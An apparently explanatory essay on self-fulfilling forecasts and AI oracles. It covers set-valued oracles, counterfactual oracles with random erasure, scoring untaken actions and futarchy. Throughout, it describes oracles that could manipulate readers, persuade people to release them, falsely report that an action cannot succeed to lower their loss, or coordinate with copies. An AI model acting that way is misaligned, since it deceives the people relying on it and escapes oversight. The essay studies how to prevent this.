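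Another option is to let the choice depend on something other than a goal, such as the starting forecast. If the newspaper's AI retrains from a first forecast of 0.5, its forecasts drift down to 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, they climb to 0.9. The choice also depends on the starting point under stop-gradient training, which keeps a system from learning to exploit its own influence, according to *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. An arbitrary starting value may still cause a bank run, even though nobody is aiming for one.

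### Reporting a set of probabilities

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) proposes that an oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance, so that the system doesn't choose which answer to give. People consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do, so Heitzig doesn't try to prevent that influence and rejects asking the oracle to answer as if nobody would read it.

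The main example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will also read the answer. The predictions 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are self-consistent, meaning each would be correct if announced. If the oracle announces no prediction, the chance is 0.4. The prediction 0.8 is unstable. Under repeated correction, a forecast that starts slightly below it falls to 0.1, and one that starts slightly above it rises to 0.9.

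The reaction function now has to take sets as inputs. Let f(C) be the chance of success if the oracle announces the set C, and let f(∅) be the chance if it gives no answer. A natural requirement is that f(C) be in C. But {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement, so somebody would still have to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it, but gives the founder no information.

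Heitzig therefore uses a stronger requirement, based on the operator

F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

F(C) is the set of reactions to C and to every subset of C, including the empty set. The announced set must satisfy F(C) = C. Then, if the oracle announces C and the founder believes only part of it, the resulting chance of success is still in C. Every value in C is also a reaction to C or one of its subsets, so none is superfluous.

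Several sets can meet this requirement, but one of them is always contained in all the others. This is the least fixed point, and it is the set the oracle reports. The argument that it exists goes back to the mathematicians Knaster and Tarski, and uses the fact that enlarging C can only enlarge F(C):

1. Consider every set C for which F(C) lies inside C. There is at least one, the set of all probabilities. Let M be what all these sets have in common.
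2. M lies inside each such C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), and therefore inside C. Since this is true of every such C, F(M) lies inside M.
3. Applying F again, F(F(M)) lies inside F(M). So F(M) is one of the sets from step 1, and M lies inside it.
4. M and F(M) lie inside each other, so they are equal. Any other solution is also one of the sets from step 1, so it contains M.

If the oracle's answer does not affect the event, M contains only the ordinary probability. The rule also treats high and low probabilities alike, because it depends only on which sets contain which others.

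A program can build the answer from the empty set by applying F repeatedly. For the startup, Heitzig assumes that the reaction to a set depends on its midpoint, and that a wide range unsettles people, which pulls the chance back towards 0.4. The first step gives {0.40}, the reaction to no answer. The second adds 0.31, the reaction to an announcement of 0.40. The third adds 0.23, the reaction to 0.31 alone, and 0.27, the reaction to 0.31 and 0.40 together. Such a sequence can approach a limit without reaching it, so Heitzig also requires the set to include its limits.

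The result contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, then only sparse, separate points up to 0.40. A founder could hardly make sense of an answer with such gaps. It also leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, which are just as self-consistent as 0.1, because the calculation starts at 0.4, below the threshold at 0.8, and only moves down from there.

Heitzig offers a remedy for each problem. To include all the self-consistent predictions, the program can start from a set that already contains them. The answer for the startup is then everything from 0.10 to 0.90, which is even-handed but gives the founder little information. To avoid gaps, the oracle can report only unbroken intervals. Suppose higher forecasts never lower the chance, and announcing a range never causes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the individual forecasts in it. The interval then runs from the chance when no answer is given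 to the self-consistent prediction that repeated correction would reach from there. Rounding the ends of the interval outwards to two decimal places guarantees that the calculation finishes.

Designers still have to choose between the small set and the even-handed one. They can choose before anyone asks a question, and other people can check that the system follows the rule. Heitzig suggests using the rule as a tie-breaker in the Scientist AI programme, which aims to build AI that makes predictions without having goals.

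The interval version still depends heavily on the estimate of what would happen with no answer. For the bank, if the chance of a run without a forecast is 0.59, repeated correction leads down to 0.10, and the oracle reports "0.10 to 0.59". If the chance is 0.61, the oracle reports "0.61 to 0.90". Depositors would probably react very differently to the two answers. A system that preferred one of them could produce it by shifting its estimate by two percentage points. The rule stops the system from choosing among valid answers, but the system still supplies the estimates the rule uses.

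Heitzig would have one network estimate the reactions and a separate search apply the rule. The network would be graded only on its accuracy. But outcomes can only test the estimate for the answer the oracle gives. If the oracle always answers, nobody observes what happens when it stays silent, and Heitzig lists how to estimate such unobserved reactions as an open question.

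## Can the system answer as if nobody will read it?

In the theatre and bank examples, the trouble is that the announcement helps cause the event. In a 2012 LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's criticism, a commenter suggested removing that cause by having the oracle forecast what would happen if it printed a blank sheet of paper, and then print that forecast. The theatre has a 50 percent chance of reaching its goal if nobody publishes a forecast, so the oracle announces 0.50. The oracle gains nothing by exaggerating, because nobody sees the forecast in the situation it describes.

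In the notation of the output reading, the answer is P(Y | do(R = blank)), the effect of one particular output. There is only one such probability, so nobody has to choose among several self-consistent predictions. But if the system answers 0.50 and people read it, the true chance becomes 0.56. It is also unclear how to train a system to answer this question, because if people always read the forecasts, every result available for scoring comes from a case where someone read one.

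### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, get the missing results by really withholding some of the answers. They call the design a counterfactual oracle, and it works like this:

1. Someone asks for a number that a machine can check later, such as a share price in three months' time.
2. The oracle produces an answer before anything has settled whether people will read it.
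3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure is rare, perhaps one time in a hundred.
4. If the answer survives, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system keeps a copy, waits three months, compares it with the actual price, and pays a reward according to a proper scoring rule.

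Let F be the share price, o the oracle's answer and S the scoring rule. Read answers earn nothing, so

expected reward = P(erased) × E[S(F, o) | erased].

The oracle's answer doesn't change the chance of erasure, and it can't change the price if nobody reads it. The scoring rule therefore works as intended, and the best answer is the expected price given that the device erased the answer. For the theatre, the expected squared-error loss after an erasure is (p − 0.5)² + 0.25. The forecast can no longer change the second term, so the best answer is 0.50.

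Everitt and colleagues use their incentive diagrams to explain the design. The answer can influence the world only when people read it, and the state of the world affects the reward only when nobody does. The system therefore never has both a reason to steer events and a way to do it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke test the design against a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one message would get people to release it and bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle that maximises reward sends such a message. In the counterfactual design, the message gets no reward because the episode ends with a reward of zero before anyone reads it.

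This argument assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automated scoring system and that it optimizes only for its reward in the current episode. A LessWrong reader objected that an oracle could answer every question with the same persuasive message, wait until somebody read it, and collect its reward after being released. The reply was that nothing after the end of an episode counts towards the reward. That is true of the reward as the designers define it, but they must also produce a system that ignores later episodes.

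### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the companies make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers respond, and the profit becomes

0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × forecast.

For a company with an undisturbed profit of 6, there are three candidate answers:

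| Question | Answer | Profit if the oracle announces that answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the profit if nobody reads a forecast? | 6 | 7.8 |
| What is the profit after an announcement of 6? | 7.8 | 8.88 |
| Which forecast is still right after people read it? | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The last answer comes from solving p = 4.2 + 0.6p. The counterfactual oracle is supposed to give the first one.

The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its only input was which company the question was about, and it learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero on those episodes but not on episodes where people read the forecast, because it had learned to predict a profit of 6 when the actual profit would be 7.8.

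More training can't close that gap, because by the formula even a perfectly trained oracle's forecast is too low by 0.3 times the undisturbed profit. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the mean squared error on read forecasts is about 19, which means a typical miss of more than 4 when the average profit is about 16.

The network had no knowledge of investors and no ability to plan, so the experiment doesn't test whether a capable system would refrain from steering. It does show how much accuracy the design loses when forecasts have a strong influence. The design also needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers if the device erases one answer in a hundred.

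### Other versions of the design

Wei Dai has pointed out that a counterfactual oracle amounts to online supervised learning, in which a model repeatedly makes a prediction, receives the correct answer, and adjusts itself to reduce the error as new cases arrive. If people read a prediction before the correct answer is determined, the answer may depend on the prediction. A developer can avoid this by picking training cases at random and hiding the predictions for those cases, which is what the erasures do.

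A model may behave like a counterfactual oracle without anyone planning it. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, note that a model trained on answers it could not affect keeps predicting as if it had no effect, even after people start relying on it. An example is a bank's model of loan defaults, fitted to records from before the bank used it. Random erasure adds fresh unread cases after people have begun to use the forecasts.

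The same paper draws the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a diagram that contains two copies of the world. Both copies share the same background facts, such as the theatre's popularity and the state of the economy. In one copy people read the answer, and in the other they don't:

answer → actual world ← background facts → unread world

The reward depends on the answer and on what happens in the unread world, where nobody reads that answer. The answer can't affect the reward through the actual world, so the system gains nothing by steering that world. The diagram specifies what to reward, but when people do read the answer, nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. Random erasure addresses this by sometimes deleting the answer before anyone reads it, so that the unread world is the actual one and can be observed.

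Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, keeps the erasures inside the system's own model. The system learns how the world works from real observations. It then builds a second, deliberately inaccurate model, which Holtman calls a planning world, where people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would score best there and displays that answer in the real world, where people can read every answer.

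The real records contain no blank screens, so the system has to predict people's behaviour in a situation it has never observed. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. For example, on a day when the oracle forecast the theatre's campaign, depositors learned nothing about their bank, which is much like seeing a blank screen.

This could bring back the inference reading's mistake. People probably ask about a bank when they are already worried about it. If so, worry is a confounder. Days with no question would be mostly calm, and a system that learned from them would underestimate the chance of a run on days when somebody asks. Random erasure avoids this problem because the device erases answers on worried and calm days alike.

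### When the erasure itself changes events

Erasing an answer may not leave the world as it would have been without an oracle. Suppose the theatre's donors expect a forecast every Monday and take a missing one as bad news, so that the chance of success drops from 0.50 to 0.42. The oracle then learns to forecast 0.42. That is correct for a week when an expected forecast is missing, but the theatre wanted to know the chance of success in a week when nobody expected one.

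Making erasures more common would make them less alarming, but people would get fewer answers. Publishing forecasts at irregular times might work better, since nobody would notice a missing one.

Some questions also require people to act after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If the device erases the answer, doctors still have to test the treatment so that there is a result to score the answer against. A hospital that tests only the treatments its oracle recommends would learn nothing from its erasures. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read depends on how accurately the system scores the erased answers.

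### Several oracles

When an answer is erased, people are likely to ask again. Another commenter in the 2012 discussion raised the problem that the oracle may know people will put the same question to a later copy of it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

To see why, suppose the theatre breaks this rule. Whenever the device erases the first oracle's answer, the theatre asks an identical copy and publishes the copy's answer. The first oracle's score now depends on an outcome that the copy's answer has influenced. If the copy answers p, the chance of success is 0.36 + 0.4p, which is therefore the first oracle's best answer. The two oracles agree only at 0.60, the self-consistent prediction. In the bank example, the same arrangement would bring back all three self-consistent predictions and the problem of choosing among them.

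The calculation takes the copy's answer as given, as in the physical version of the output reading. In the logical version, the first oracle reasons that both programs do the same calculation and so will give the same answer. A higher forecast from the first oracle then implies a higher published forecast and a more predictable campaign. The best-scoring answer is 0.80, as it was when people read every forecast. Commenters worried about this in 2012 too, suggesting that many copies of a predictor might coordinate to make one another's forecasts more accurate.

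Forecasts can also overlap in time. Suppose an oracle predicts the same share price every week for the 13 weeks before a given date. If the device erases one forecast, people still read the other 12. The chance that 13 independent erasures, each with probability 0.01, all happen is 1 in 10²⁶, so the device would have to erase the whole series with a single draw. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design allows for this, since one erasure can cover several questions whose scores the system adds up. But with one draw every quarter, an erasure with probability 0.01 would happen about once in 25 years.

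A single organisation can follow such rules, but it can't stop others from publishing forecasts. If investors turn to a rival company's oracle whenever the first one goes blank, the first oracle is scored on episodes in which investors are reading the rival's forecasts. Holtman's version has the same weakness if the people in its planning world consult a second oracle when their screens are blank.

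### The wrong world

Heitzig objects to the question itself. Someone who asks an oracle for a forecast knows they will read it, and once they do, the assumption that nobody reads the answer is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the forecast describes a different world from the one the reader is in.

In Heitzig's startup example, the chance of success is 0.40 if the oracle gives no answer, so a counterfactual oracle reports 0.40. The founder and her investors find this discouraging, and the chance drops to 0.31. The founder wanted to know her actual chance of success, but the oracle gave her the chance she would have had without its answer.

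This objection doesn't apply to many useful questions, such as how much rain will fall tomorrow, because the correct answer doesn't depend on whether anyone reads it. Erasure may still be worthwhile for such questions if the oracle writes long answers, since a persuasive passage could influence other things its readers do.

People sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer, even when reading it changes what happens. Holtman points out that people who ask about future dangers hope to prove the forecast wrong. If an oracle predicts that a river will flood a town and kill 50 people, the residents can leave. A self-consistent forecast must account for their leaving, so it might be that nobody will die, which gives them less reason to go.

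Readers can also correct the answer themselves. Anyone who follows the 26 companies can see that profits come out 30 percent above the published forecasts, and can privately correct a forecast of 6 to 7.8. The correction fails if they publish it and people respond to it as they would to a forecast, because the profit then rises to 8.88.

The commenter who proposed the blank page had a simpler remedy. The oracle would also calculate what happens if people read its answer. If the two results differed by more than some threshold, it would add a warning that the reader's reaction might make the forecast inaccurate. The founder would then at least know not to rely on the 0.40. The warning could also affect her, but the oracle could only include it or leave it out, which leaves little room for steering.

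None of this helps much when the reader needs to know what effect the answer will have. Suppose the water officials ask for the chance of a good outcome. A counterfactual oracle gives them the chance if they decide without its answer, which is 0.93. That forecast is correct, but they can't learn from it whether to flush the pipes or whether they would do better with advice.

Heitzig cites two papers connected with the Scientist AI programme as suggesting that people ask an oracle only counterfactual questions, and he presents the blank-page question as the simplest version of that proposal. The earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), doesn't make that suggestion. In it, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues study how to limit the risk from an action when several theories of the world fit the data. Their approach is to find the theories that are still plausible, take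 the one that predicts the most harm, and reject the action if the predicted harm is too high.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, cite Armstrong and O'Rourke and recommend counterfactual questions, but of a different kind. They propose asking how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer, q, and then repeating the question with other values of q. This is the output reading. For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, the answers are 4.2 if q is 0, 7.8 if q is 6, and 10.5 if q is 10.5. These answers trace out the reaction function. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, likewise want their system to forecast the effects of its own published answers.

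The wrong-world objection doesn't apply to these questions, since they are about the answer people will actually read. The remaining problem is choosing which answer to publish. If several are self-consistent, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing among them without regard to the consequences, for example by taking the one that commits to the least about the future. This is similar in spirit to Heitzig's own rule. They also say that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

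## How can forecasts about actions nobody takes be scored?

Karnofsky's program runs its prediction function on every candidate action, but people take only one. They can see how that action turns out but can't check the forecasts for the others.

Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.60 and action B with probability 0.05. The user takes whichever has the higher forecast, and the forecaster's loss is the squared error of the forecast for that action:

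| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | User takes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.05 | A | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.05 | B | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |

The forecaster cuts its expected loss by 80 percent by reporting that A cannot succeed. The false report adds nothing to its loss, because nobody tries A, but the user's chance of success drops from 60 percent to 5 percent. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would show no error, since the forecast for B is exactly right.

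In the theatre example, the forecaster gained by changing the event it was forecasting. Here it gains by changing which action the user takes, though its forecasts don't affect how well either action works. The user asked about the actions themselves, but to find the best-scoring pair of reports, the forecaster has to adopt the output reading and predict how the user will respond to each pair.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital whose patients have a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. Whether a patient will die is easier to predict without extra care, so a forecaster scores best by predicting a 90 percent chance of death without it and a higher chance with it. A hospital that believed these forecasts would withhold the care.

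### Why a better scoring rule is not enough

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that this problem affects every symmetric scoring rule, not only squared error. If the user always takes the action with the best forecast, no such rule makes honesty the best policy for a single forecaster. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it rewards accuracy without regard to which outcome the user wants. Under such a rule, an honest forecast of 5 percent has the same expected score as one of 95 percent, and both score better in expectation than one of 60 percent.

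A designer can avoid the result by dropping symmetry. With squared error, adding a bonus of 1 whenever the action succeeds is enough. An honest forecaster's expected score is then 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 if the user takes A and 0.05 − 0.0475 = 0.0025 if the user takes B, so it has an incentive to get the user to take A. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies rules for an expert who recommends one action and forecasts only what will follow from it. The user always follows the recommendation, so the implementation and output readings agree, provided the recommendation has no other effect.

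The drawback is that someone has to put a number on how good each outcome is. That is easy when the outcome is whether a project finished on time, but very hard for most decisions people would want a powerful AI's help with. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the user wants or their ability to report it.

### Giving every action a chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, keep the scoring neutral and change how the user chooses. The user draws the action by lottery. The forecasts can affect the odds, but every action must have some chance of being drawn. The scorer then divides the score by the probability that the drawn action had in the lottery.

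Suppose the action with the higher forecast gets a 90 percent chance and the other gets 10 percent. With honest forecasts, the expected loss is

0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475 / 0.1) = 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875.

The lottery's probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by shifting them. If it reports 0 for A, the expected squared error for A rises to 0.60 and the total to 0.6475.

Chen and colleagues also proved that no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best if some action might have no chance of being taken. Two forecasters who disagree only about that action would have the same expected score for any given report, so no rule can make honesty strictly best for both.

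This method elicits the implementation reading because a lottery's result doesn't depend on the hidden state. Suppose instead that the water officials decide, and that they flush exactly when they detect contamination. They then skip flushing only when the pipes are clean, so a forecaster scored on their decisions does best by honestly forecasting a 1.00 chance of a good outcome for "no flush", which is the inference reading. If a lottery decided, "no flush" would sometimes come up when the pipes were contaminated, and the best forecast would be 0.86. Pearl's formula also divided by the action's probability to correct the town's old records.

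The drawback is that officials who know the pipes are contaminated must sometimes leave them alone because of the lottery's result. Chen and colleagues admit that a promise to follow the lottery is "simply not credible" even from a manager who is choosing between two software developers and would have to risk hiring the slower one.

Taking the bad action less often does less harm but makes the scores more extreme. If the lottery picks B once in 1,000 decisions, the score of a forecast about B is multiplied by 1,000. As the chance approaches zero, the most the scorer might have to pay grows without limit. Training a model this way would also take a great many decisions, since most of them provide no information about B. Some actions are so harmful that the lottery should never pick them.

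*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the lottery when the user has some evidence of their own about each action. It scores every forecast against that evidence instead of the outcome, so the user can always take the action that looks best. But experts then earn nothing for knowledge that the user's evidence doesn't reflect.

### Predictors that compete

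Hudson keeps the neutral scoring and the simple choice, and adds a second predictor. Each predictor's score is its accuracy score minus the average accuracy score of the others, so the scores add up to zero. The user takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any predictor.

If both predictors report honestly on A and B, the user takes A and both have an expected score of zero. If both report 0 for A, the user takes B and they still score zero, but either could do better by honestly reporting 0.60 for A. The user would then take A, and the honest predictor's expected loss would be 0.24 while the other's would be 0.60, so the honest predictor would gain 0.36. Exaggerating B also lowers a predictor's score. If it reports 0.90 for B, the user takes B, but the predictor loses about 0.72 to an honest rival. A predictor gains nothing by steering the user towards a more predictable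 action, because that action is also easier for its rival to predict.

Hudson's main theorem assumes at least two predictors, each of which knows the true probabilities for every action and picks the report with the best expected score given what the others report. It also assumes a symmetric and strictly proper underlying scoring rule. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the user takes the best action and every predictor's forecast for it is correct. Hudson also proved that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this, so developers are unlikely to get these incentives by accident.

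The forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong. Both predictors could, for instance, report 0.50 for B. To profit from the other's mistake, one of them would have to get the user to take B by forecasting above 0.60, which would be an even bigger mistake. The user would still take A, but would think B was nearly as good. This matters if people want to see the alternatives, as Karnofsky did. To fix this, Hudson proposes a lottery among only those actions the user would be willing to risk, so that nobody has to give a catastrophic action any chance of being chosen.

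The user also has to describe the actions in enough detail. If someone asks only which restaurant to go to, a predictor can still influence what they order. A detailed list may be very long, but Hudson shows that the user can search it by repeatedly comparing one half with the other. A list of 1,000 actions takes about ten comparisons.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences favoured the actions whose forecasts it liked better. During training, models could learn from how their forecasts affected the user's choice. Models trained with ordinary scoring became more accurate about the actions the user took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The user's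 results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and the user ended up better off.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Letting a model compete with an identical copy worked about as well as stopping it from learning from its effect on the user. Having two slightly different predictions from the same model compete reduced the manipulation faster and further. Because the models were tiny and their training pushed them towards manipulation, the results support the theorem's logic but are weak evidence of how a highly capable system would behave.

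Identical copies also raise the problem of the thousand phones. If a predictor reasons that its copy will report the same thing it does, it expects a score of zero whatever it reports and has no reason to be honest. The theorem treats the rival's report as fixed, as in the physical version of the output reading. Hudson's training also holds the copy's forecast fixed while adjusting the model.

The forecasts are conditional on the user taking the action, which is the inference reading. They agree with the implementation reading if the user decides from the reports alone and all the predictors have the same information, because the choice then reveals nothing new. Hudson lists relaxing the assumption of shared information as future work. That assumption doesn't hold for betting markets, since their purpose is to combine what different people know.

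### Markets that choose policies

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to advise on decisions. Suppose a company's board is considering dismissing the chief executive. One market takes bets on the share price if the board dismisses the executive, and another takes bets on the price if it doesn't. After the decision, everyone who bet in the market for the option the board rejected gets a refund. Hanson later extended the idea to a form of government called futarchy, in which voters choose the goals and market prices determine which policies are adopted to achieve them.

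Refunds still tempt experts to misreport. Chen and colleagues imagine a manager who hires whichever of two developers the market rates more likely to finish on time. The forecasts are 60 percent for A and 80 percent for B, and the market pays for improvements on the previous forecast. An expert thinks the right figures are 70 and 80 percent. Correcting only A's figure earns nothing, because the manager still hires B. If the expert also pushes B's figure below 70 percent, the manager hires A and the expert gets paid for correcting A's figure.

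A market of honest traders can also mislead. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional prices reflect P(Y | A), while decisions need P(Y | do(A)). Suppose traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but have heard a rumour that the company's chair may hate the current chief executive enough to damage the company. A dismissal would make the rumour more credible, so the share price conditional on dismissal may be lower than the price conditional on retention, even though the dismissal itself would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same general point in 2015.

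Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that letting the market make the decision does not solve this. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. If traders expect someone to find out which way B lands, they should pay more for B. If B turns out to land heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay. Otherwise, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

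Dynomight also argued that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as cancelled bets are refunded, because people who disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases expect the same payout. The proof by Chen and colleagues uses much the same reasoning.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran the coin market and revealed B's nature 24 hours before trading closed. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of B quickly rose to about 90 percent. The newsletter's objection was that real decisions seldom involve known odds and a scheduled revelation. It also described a market that picked moves in rock-paper-scissors and beat a human opponent 4–3, but luck could easily produce that score.

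The commenter So8res replied that Dynomight's reasoning doesn't apply to a trader whose own bid decides which coin the organisers flip. If nobody will learn more about B, whoever pushes its price above A's pays over 60 cents for a contract worth 59. Dynomight accepted that the last bidder has a reason to be truthful, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that the coin prices were biased and blamed the order of events. Traders set the prices before new information came out, and the decision maker then used that information. In Bailey's market, the bias had disappeared by the time the market closed.

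Dynomight had also devised a version where the problem remains. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers reveal coin B, so either event is equally likely to come first. Contracts on B stand if the market closes first, or if the organisers first reveal that B lands heads, which together make up 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795 of all cases. They pay out in 0.59 of all cases, so a fair price is 0.59 / 0.795 ≈ 0.74. At that price, the organisers flip B if the market closes first, and they would do so even if A had a 70 percent chance of landing heads, compared with 59 percent for B.

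Hanson proposes holding a separate market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he says causal and conditional estimates differ only when the decision relies on information the prices don't include. He therefore wants decision makers to trade themselves, and organisers to announce the exact decision time. Under those conditions, the prices would give the implementation reading. For the water system, an engineer who notices an odd smell would have to bet on it before the officials decide. Hanson and Dynomight largely agree about what the coin markets show, and the practical question is how often organisations can meet Hanson's conditions.

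*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias remains even then. Its main example is a proposal to build a wasteful bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. If traders believe that a market would approve the bull only in good times, approval becomes a sign of good times. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and welfare is 0.5 in good times and 0 in bad times. Building the bull lowers welfare by 0.1. If the market approves the bull in 70 percent of good times and 30 percent of bad times, expected welfare is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.25 given approval and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 given rejection, so the prices favour building it.

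However, the essay's model assumes those approval rates instead of deriving them from how people trade. If the closing prices already reflect everything traders know about the economy, approval reveals nothing new. The essay accepts that the bias shrinks when traders are well informed, but points out that such markets are most useful when traders aren't well informed.

Random decisions could help here too, but only if the market separates them from the rest. Deciding 5 percent of cases by coin flip and settling all the bets as usual would reduce the bull's advantage only from 0.10 to 0.09. The market could instead refund every bet except those on the randomly decided cases. The prices would then give the implementation reading even if officials used those prices to make the remaining decisions. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* defends futarchy this way.

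This makit cheap to manipulate the prices. The bronze bull essay describes a hypothetical bad contractor, Pork, Inc., bidding against a better one. The government decides 1 percent of cases by coin flip, and in the rest it picks the contractor with the higher price 80 percent of the time. If Pork keeps its own price higher, it wins the contract through the price in 79 percent of cases, but has to honour its bets only when it wins the coin flip, in 0.5 percent. It could risk almost 160 times the contract's value on false bets and still break even. Other traders would have little reason to correct the price, because they would nearly always get a refund.

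The theorems of Chen and colleagues and of Hudson don't cover Pork, because they assume forecasters care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules for experts who have a stake in the decision.

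## Does training settle which reading the system learns?

The theorems about scoring rules assume a forecaster that always gives the report with the best expected score. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its forecasts fit a set of past cases, and the model may end up with any procedure that fits them, not necessarily the one the theorems assume.

Training on past cases settles part of the question. In the town's old records, 78 percent of flushes turned out well. On those flushes, a forecast of 0.78 has an expected squared error of about 0.17, compared with about 0.19 for the implementation answer, 0.90. Training on the records therefore pushes a model towards the inference reading whenever an action appears in its input as one more fact. But the records predate the model, so they can't show what happens when people read its forecasts.

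### Four procedures with the same training score

Rubi and Johannes examine this gap in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023). Their oracle learns from historical data, which its own predictions never influenced. Suppose a model learns to forecast fundraising campaigns from years when nobody published forecasts. It could learn any of these procedures, which give different answers once the theatre's donors read them:

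| Procedure | Forecast for the theatre |
|---|---|
| Report the chance if nobody reads a forecast | 0.50 |
| Report the chance if people read the first procedure's forecast | 0.56 |
| Report a number that is still right after people read it | 0.60 |
| Report the number with the best expected score | 0.80 |

The reaction function is flat in the training data. A campaign with a 50 percent chance of success has that chance whatever the model outputs, so f(p) = 0.50 for every p. The first two procedures give 0.50, the only solution of f(p) = p is 0.50, and the expected score under a proper scoring rule is highest at 0.50. All four procedures make the same forecast in every training case, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them.

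Rubi and Johannes call an oracle factual if it predicts the real world, where its answer can influence the people who read it, and counterfactual if it predicts a world without that influence. They call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every effect of its prediction when choosing what to predict. A counterfactual oracle need not be consequence-blind. Someone who says whether Harry Potter would beat Superman is talking about an invented world, but may still choose the answer to impress their friends. Similarly, an oracle could forecast a world where nobody reads its answer and still skew that forecast to influence its real readers.

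An oracle that didn't know anyone read its answers would have no reason to do this. Rubi and Johannes think this ignorance would be safer than a counterfactual goal, but much harder to produce. A developer would have to remove every clue from the training data, and a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions" might be enough for the oracle to work out its situation.

### Effects on other questions

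A myopic oracle chooses each prediction only for that prediction's accuracy. A non-myopic one also accounts for how its answer will affect other predictions. Training can't distinguish the two if the answers never influence which questions come next.

Suppose one model maximises its total accuracy, where accuracy on each question is 1 minus the squared error, and another minimises its total squared error. Over a training set of N questions, the first total is N minus the second, so the same forecasts are best for both. After deployment, the number of questions can change. The first model then gains if people ask it many easy questions, and the second gains if they stop asking. Either might give a worse answer today to bring that about. Counterfactual oracles can be non-myopic too, since their answers affect what people ask next.

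The same gap appears with copies. Rubi and Johannes distinguish causal oracles, which consider only the effects of their own output, from acausal ones, which also consider what it implies about the outputs of similar systems. These correspond to the physical and logical versions of the output reading. An acausal oracle can be myopic and still manipulate people. It might give a slightly inaccurate answer because doing so implies that its copies will too, and their answers make its own question easier to answer.

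An oracle might aim to give its best estimate now or to turn out right in the end. If it later gets a chance to affect the event, only the second aim gives it a reason to make its forecast come true. Historical data contain no such chances, so training on them does not distinguish between the two aims.

Rubi and Johannes think simplicity gives some reason for optimism. A procedure that reports its estimate has less to calculate than one that makes the same estimate and then works out which report would score best. Since the extra calculation doesn't improve performance in training, a model may never learn it. That is an argument against the last procedure in the table, but it doesn't help determine which of the other three a model would learn, since they differ in what they estimate. Rubi and Johannes concluded that full consequence-blindness was unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody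 knew how to train for it.

### Prompts as evidence

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies this thinking to language models. It treats a language model as a predictor of what would appear in its training data, and a prompt as an observation. The model infers which states of the world would probably have produced the observation, then predicts what comes next. For example, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday.

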